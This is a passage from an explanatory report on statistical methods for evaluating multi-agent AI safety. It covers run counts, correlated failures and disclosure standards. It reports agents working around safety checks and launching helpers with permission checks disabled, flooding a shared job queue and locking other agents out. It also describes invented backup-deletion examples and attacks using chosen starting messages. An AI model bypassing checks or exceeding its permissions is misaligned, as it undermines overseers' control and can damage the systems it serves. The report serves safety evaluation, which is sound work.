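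Matched seeds can reduce the number of runs needed to compare two designs. The evaluator runs both designs with the same random inputs and analyses the difference within each pair. If the paired outcomes have correlation r, the required number of runs is multiplied by 1 − r. With r = 0.5, the 131 runs per design in the earlier example become 66.

The saving depends on the correlation, so matching the token sampler's seeds helps little once the two texts differ. Matching works better for inputs outside the model, such as the order in which agents speak, which persona each agent gets, or when a tool fails. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* includes a condition of this kind, in which all branches share the game's randomness while the agent's choices stay independent.

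### How many runs researchers use

Published simulation studies often have too few runs for these calculations or do not report the number. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 simulations with language-model agents and could not determine the number of runs in 37 percent of the papers they scored on this item. The figure is approximate because one person did all the scoring.

Four of the seven case studies in SocioVerse2 use a single run. One of them simulates 250,000 households over 75 months to estimate consumer confidence. If the households do not influence one another, their large number makes the average precise. If they do, the effective sample size could be far smaller, and one run is not enough to measure how much smaller. The ten worlds of Alisch and colleagues and the 30 runs of the simulated technology forum are enough to estimate averages and moderate spreads, but too few to rule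 out an outcome that occurs in 5 percent of runs.

Single runs are also common in benchmarks. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and software on 107 planning problems, running one combination three times and each of the others once. Because the problems are separate, much of the luck averages out within a run. But Kimi K2.6 scored 27.1 percent and DeepSeek V4 Flash 26.2 percent, a gap of one problem, which a second run could easily reverse.

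*SwarmResearch* (2026) argues that developers of a method should tell users how many runs to do. A user with 50 dollars for a task could buy three runs at about 17 dollars each or one long run, and developers should say which gives the more representative result. The paper notes that some search methods need more than five runs on some tasks for a stable estimate. It recommends one run for its own system, arguing that many independent search agents already make the result more stable. That is plausible if the agents are independent, but only repeated runs of the whole system can confirm it.

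## What repeated runs can support in a safety claim

A developer who has run a multi-agent system 59 times without a failure can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one run in twenty fails. That does not prove the system is safe or show how it will behave with real users. The table sorts safety claims by the evidence they need. The examples are about an invented team of agents that maintains a company's servers.

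| Claim | Evidence | Worded properly | Worded too strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure can happen | One run | "In one run, the agents deleted the only backup." | "These agents delete backups." |
| How often it happens | Many replicate runs | "The agents deleted the backup in 6 of 60 runs (95 percent interval: 5 to 20 percent)." | "One in ten customers will lose a backup." |
| It is rarer than a stated bound | Enough runs for that bound | "We saw no deletion in 59 runs of this configuration, so the rate is below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence." | "The agents do not delete backups." |
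| One design is safer than another | Many runs of both designs on the same tasks | "The team failed in 12 of 200 runs with a safety lead and in 30 of 200 without one, a difference of 9 points (95 percent interval: 3 to 15)." | "A safety lead makes agent teams safe." |
| The deployed system will behave as tested | All of the above, plus reasons to think that deployment resembles the tests | "We expect a rate below 5 percent while the model, team size and tasks stay as tested, and we will monitor for changes." | "Testing has shown that the deployed system is safe." |

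In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. That run proves that agents can flood a shared queue, but it is little evidence of how often they do. Later runs without flooding would lower the estimated rate, but the failure would still be possible.

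A rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce, but in some of those runs one agent had locked the others out before giving way. An evaluator who scores only the ending would count these runs as successes, even though they would be failures if lockouts were scored, so the evaluator must define failure before the runs start.

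### A deployment is often a single run

A company may start an agent system once and keep it running for months. A 5 percent failure rate then means a 5 percent chance that its only run fails. If the company instead starts a new run every day, a failure rate of 1 percent per run gives a 97 percent chance of at least one failure in a year.

Run length also matters. If an evaluator sees no failure in 59 one-hour runs, the failure rate could still be almost 5 percent per hour. If every hour carried that risk, a system running for 24 hours would have about a 71 percent chance of failing. The risk may also rise over time, as memories fill up and agents build on one another's mistakes, and short runs cannot show this.

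### Two systems with the same average failure rate

Two hypothetical systems each have 10,000 agents, and each agent has a 1 percent chance of failing during a run. In one system, the agents fail independently. In the other, all of them fail together in 1 percent of runs, and none fail in the rest.

| | Independent failures | Joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failed agents per run | 100 | 100 |
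| Standard deviation between runs | 10 | 995 |
| Runs without any failed agent | Practically none | 99% |
| Runs in which more than 500 agents fail | Practically none | 1% |

If every failed agent does the same amount of damage, both systems do equal damage on average. But if the company has enough staff to take over from 500 agents, the staff can always cope with independent failures, while joint failures overwhelm them in one run out of a hundred.

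Testing agents one at a time gives a 1 percent failure rate for both systems. Testing one full run of the system with joint failures is even more misleading, because there is a 99 percent chance that all 10,000 agents succeed. An evaluator who treats these as 10,000 independent successes would put the failure rate below 0.03 percent, when it is 1 percent. Only more runs can correct this, and an evaluator needs 299 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the joint failure at least once.

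Partial dependence also matters. Even a correlation of 0.01 between any two agents' failures raises the standard deviation of the number of failed agents from 10 to 100.

Agents that share a model may fail together because they tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time.

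*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) measured how much such dependence can matter when the average stays the same. The researchers put a number in each agent's prompt, giving the nine agents in a group either the same number or nine different ones. Across the 24 groups, both conditions used the same set of prompts. With the model Sol, agents sent 160 of 216 requests to option A when their group shared a number, and 158 when the numbers differed. But groups with a shared number completed an average of 5.12 of eight jobs, and none completed all eight. Groups with different numbers averaged 7.25, and nine of them completed all eight. A Gemini model gave similar results. The model Haiku chose A in every condition, so different numbers don't make every model's agents act differently.

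### Why tests of one agent or a small group may not transfer

Anthropic also tested whether groups use facts that only one member knows. Four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and these private facts combined favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Across 400 episodes per model, groups chose correctly about 85 percent of the time with Mythos 5 and only 17 to 36 percent with the other models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have, and may have dangerous capabilities that none of them has.

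Tests of single agents can still predict a group's behavior if they reproduce what each agent will see in the group. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, the tests had to include each agent's number of contacts, and averaging responses across agents with different numbers of contacts gave wrong predictions. For three of the four posts, the averaged response overestimated how easily cascades would start. For the fourth, on a sparse network, it missed a large cascade. An evaluator could not have worked out the size of the error from the shape of the network alone.

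Results from small groups can mislead too. In the naming game, Llama agents reversed their usual choice once there were six or more of them. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), teams of agents shared a computing budget. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 percent of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10 percent did in teams of sixteen. Teams of different sizes worked on different scenarios, which may explain part of the drop.

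### Accurate predictions of agents, inaccurate predictions of groups

Because full runs are expensive, an evaluator might replace the language models with simple formulas fitted to their behaviour. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) tested whether formulas that better predict single agents also better predict the group. The main data were 9,455 published runs in which 32 agents on a network repeatedly agreed or disagreed with a statement over eight rounds. The runs used four small or older models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

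Each formula gives the probability that an agent will agree in the next round. One uses the agent's own opinions and the average opinion of the whole population. Another also uses the opinions of the agent's neighbours, and a third adds opinions from earlier rounds. Itkin scored each formula in two ways:

1. The individual test gives the formula the recorded opinions in one round and compares its probabilities with what each agent did in the next. The score is the *log loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the formula gave to the opinion the agent actually expressed.
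2. The group test gives the formula only the opening opinions. The formula then generates all later rounds from its own output, 200 times per start, and Itkin compares the average share of agents that agree with the share in the real runs.

Adding the neighbours' opinions improved individual prediction in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test set. On new questions, log loss fell by 0.15, so the typical probability given to the correct answer rose by about 16 percent. The error in the predicted share of agreeing agents fell by only 1.6 percentage points. When the network was also new, individual prediction improved almost as much, but the improvement in group prediction was no longer statistically clear. Adding earlier opinions improved individual prediction slightly and had no detectable effect on group prediction.

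For Llama on matters of opinion and new networks, using the neighbours' opinions improved the log loss from 0.183 to 0.145 but worsened the group error from about 21 to 27 percentage points. A formula that ignored all other agents had the worst log loss of the three, 0.224, but the smallest group error, about 9 points. Itkin chose this case because the reversal was so clear, so it is not typical.

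A good score on individual choices guarantees little about the accuracy of the group's predicted share. Let D be the sum, over all agents and rounds, of the average amount by which the formula's log loss exceeds the lowest possible value. If agents choose independently within each round, the error in the group's expected share is at most √(D/2). With 32 agents and eight rounds, an excess of just 0.01 per choice gives D = 2.56 and a limit of 113 percentage points, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 100 points anyway. To guarantee an error below 5 points, the excess would have to be below 0.00002 per choice. The actual error may be far smaller than the limit, but only a comparison with complete runs can show that.

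Itkin then held the formulas fixed and collected 192 new runs on 24 new statements. Earlier tests had suggested that using past opinions made forecasts worse for a Gemma model and better for a Qwen model, but the new runs did not confirm this for forecasts made from the start. When forecasts could use data from the first three rounds, the best formula for Qwen used only how often agents had kept or changed their opinions so far. Its squared error was about a tenth of that of an adjusted formula that included neighbours' opinions.

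The study's published data contain only two to four usable runs of each combination of question and network to compare against, and some of the later tests have only one. Generating more simulated runs does not make up for this. Itkin's confidence intervals reflect variation between questions, so they do not measure how much the real outcome would change if the language models ran again.

### Teams compared with single agents

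Two studies from late 2026 compare teams of newer models with single agents, using many complete runs. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to 1,000 dollars per patient, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases the program caught among 100 test patients. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, each of whom wrote one part of the program.

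Teams scored 59 points lower than a single agent with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, about 5 with Opus 4.1, and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted a model's gap on one task from its gap on the other.

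Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. The adjustment does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, and the model that identified them in the transcripts had access to each run's result. The behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task.

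The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back into the range of single agents' scores. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each model and configuration about 30 times and calculated confidence intervals from the variation between runs. The successful remedies also improved the 10th percentile, the score that about one run in ten falls below. They call this score the worst case, although some runs do worse. A disaster that happens in 5 percent of runs would also be absent from 30 runs 21 percent of the time. They left out runs that timed out or crashed, which could bias the comparison if those runs differed from the rest. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude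 family.

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that work for different people and share a resource. They compared a coordinator, which is one agent that serves everyone, with a team in which each person has a separate agent. They used 77 scenarios and up to five models. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when team members could send messages.

| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
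|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, with shared food orders and bookings, the coordinator met one user's specific request about twice as often as the team did. Clear instructions could put the team ahead. When every clinic agent was told not to offer an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call, the Opus 5 team succeeded 95 percent of the time across all clinic scenarios, compared with 84 percent for the coordinator.

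Each type of team usually ran each scenario 20 times. The intervals come mostly from variation between runs and apply only to the scenarios tested. Pooling 25 scenarios gives 500 runs per type of team, enough to measure an average success rate near 50 percent to within about 4 percentage points. For a single scenario, the margin is about 22 points. A user whose situation resembles one scenario therefore learns much less from the study than the narrow interval for the average suggests.

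Paliskara and colleagues also show why testing a remedy requires a control group. They repeated failed runs from the food and booking scenarios, with various changes and with none. When they changed nothing, 45.5 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs now met the request. The figure was 47.4 percent when only a lead agent could complete the order, and 73.1 percent when a rule blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. If a failed run succeeds when it is repeated once with a fix, the success may therefore reflect only ordinary variation between runs.

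Both studies support the claim that one design did better than another on the tasks tested. Neither has enough runs per scenario to rule out rare failures, because even 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent.

### What a system card discloses

AI companies publish *system cards* that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists its multi-agent tests under capabilities, and its table of contents has no multi-agent heading in the chapters on agentic safety and alignment. The tests use 166 programming tasks to compare a single agent with a team of five and with a lead agent that can create helpers. The five-agent team reached a score of 0.6 twice as fast as the single agent.

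The shaded intervals in these results come from variation between tasks, and the description does not give the number of times each team attempted each task. These intervals may be enough to compare average speed, but they do not show how much a team's result on one task would change in a second run. The same card averages five runs for several single-agent benchmarks.

The card gives more detail about the configuration. It reports that safety filters passed at least one turn to a different model, Opus 5, in 72 percent of the multi-agent episodes, though such turns made up under 1 percent of the total. Other researchers need this detail to repeat the test properly.

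The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks, or started helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single model responses). In a million completions, that would be fewer than 100 incidents, which could be spread across unrelated tasks or all come from one group of agents. Reporting the number of affected runs would distinguish the two cases.

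Anthropic's research on groups of agents gives more of this information, including the number of episodes per model for two of its results (120 and 400). For other findings, such as the flooded job queue, it describes single runs.

### Objections: cost, realism and better design

One objection to repeated runs is that they use many tokens. Paliskara and colleagues report that running each of 74 scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per run. Running every scenario 59 times would take about 200 billion. Models also change quickly, and a new model is a new configuration. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to the September models after ten weeks.

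These costs are a good reason to concentrate runs on the failures that would do the most damage, and to stop early when a design fails often. They do not make a small number of runs more informative. A developer who can afford only ten runs can still publish the results, along with the highest failure rate that the results don't rule out.

Another objection is that no test reproduces deployment. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to act less alike than in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude, so tests may overstate the risk of joint failure. But deployed agents will also meet agents with conflicting goals, run for longer and work in larger numbers, which could increase the risk. More laboratory runs would not settle this, but a developer can start with several separate small installations and compare them before expanding. These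 act as replicate runs under real conditions, although larger groups may still behave differently.

Keeping the installations permanently separate also limits the damage. Suppose the 10,000 agents in the earlier example work in ten isolated groups of 1,000, and each group has an independent 1 percent chance of failing as a whole. The average number of failed agents per run is still 100, but the chance that all 10,000 fail together is now negligible. However, the chance that at least one group fails rises from 1 to almost 10 percent. Isolation helps when failures spread from agent to agent, but not when every agent has the same flaw and meets the same trigger.

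Reducing the divergence between runs may also take fewer resources than measuring it. Agents can record a first judgment before they see anyone else's, or work without popularity counts. In AI committees, a shorter memory slowed the divergence. When runs vary less, an evaluator also needs fewer of them to compare two designs.

These measures can make a system more consistent without making it safer. In Anthropic's test with unshared facts, most agents would probably favour the worse option at first, because the facts they share point to it. A vote on independent first judgments would then give the wrong answer in nearly every run. Hiding the counts removes useful as well as misleading information, and a shorter memory can remove an agent's earlier warning. The changed system is a new configuration, so it needs its own runs, though perhaps not as many.

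### Attackers can choose how a run starts

A failure rate measured over random starts does not limit how often a deliberate attack can succeed. Suppose one run in 1,000 begins with a message that always causes a failure. An evaluator who does 299 runs has a 74 percent chance of seeing no failures, and in that case would correctly conclude that the rate is below 1 percent. But an attacker who can send that message can cause a failure every time.

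An attacker can anchor a run early by choosing the first message or the agents that share a post first. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* randomly picked the first agents to share a post in its simulated networks. On a sparse network, one post that started with 1.6 percent of the agents reached 73 percent. An attacker could instead pick the agents with the most contacts, and might need fewer of them.

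Anthropic tested how well agents cope with a dishonest source. One of four scripted informants lied about things like the speed of a route, but agents could detect the lies using the others' reports. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 percent of the time, while the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. Tests like this measure resistance to one attack. To make claims about attacks, an evaluator has to force harmful starts, search for the worst ones and report the failure rate for each. Even then, an attacker may find a start that the evaluator did not try.

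### What a report should disclose

Itkin recommends fixing the quantity of interest, the acceptable error and the length of the forecast in advance, and comparing the results with simple baselines. These rules also suit safety tests. A report on repeated multi-agent tests should state:

- which of the five kinds of claim it makes, how it defines a failure, and whether the evaluators chose that definition before the runs;
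- the full configuration, including model versions, prompts, tools, memory limits, number of agents, who can see whose messages, and any model that takes over when a filter intervenes;
- how each run began, and whether chance, the evaluator or a simulated attacker chose the start;
- what differed between runs, such as seeds or wording, and what they shared, such as a server, a website or stored memories;
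- the number of runs for each configuration and each task, including runs that crashed or timed out, with the reason for leaving any out;
- the outcome of every run and the number of agents that failed in it, as well as the averages;
- whether the confidence intervals come from variation between runs, tasks or agents, and whether they apply to new tasks;
- the results of the same agents working alone and, for any remedy, the results of repeating the runs without it;
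- how the evaluators scored the runs and, if a language model did the scoring, how often it agreed with people;
- how long the runs lasted, how the tests differed from the planned deployment, and which changes to the system would require new tests;
- which deliberate attacks the evaluators tried, and how often each succeeded.
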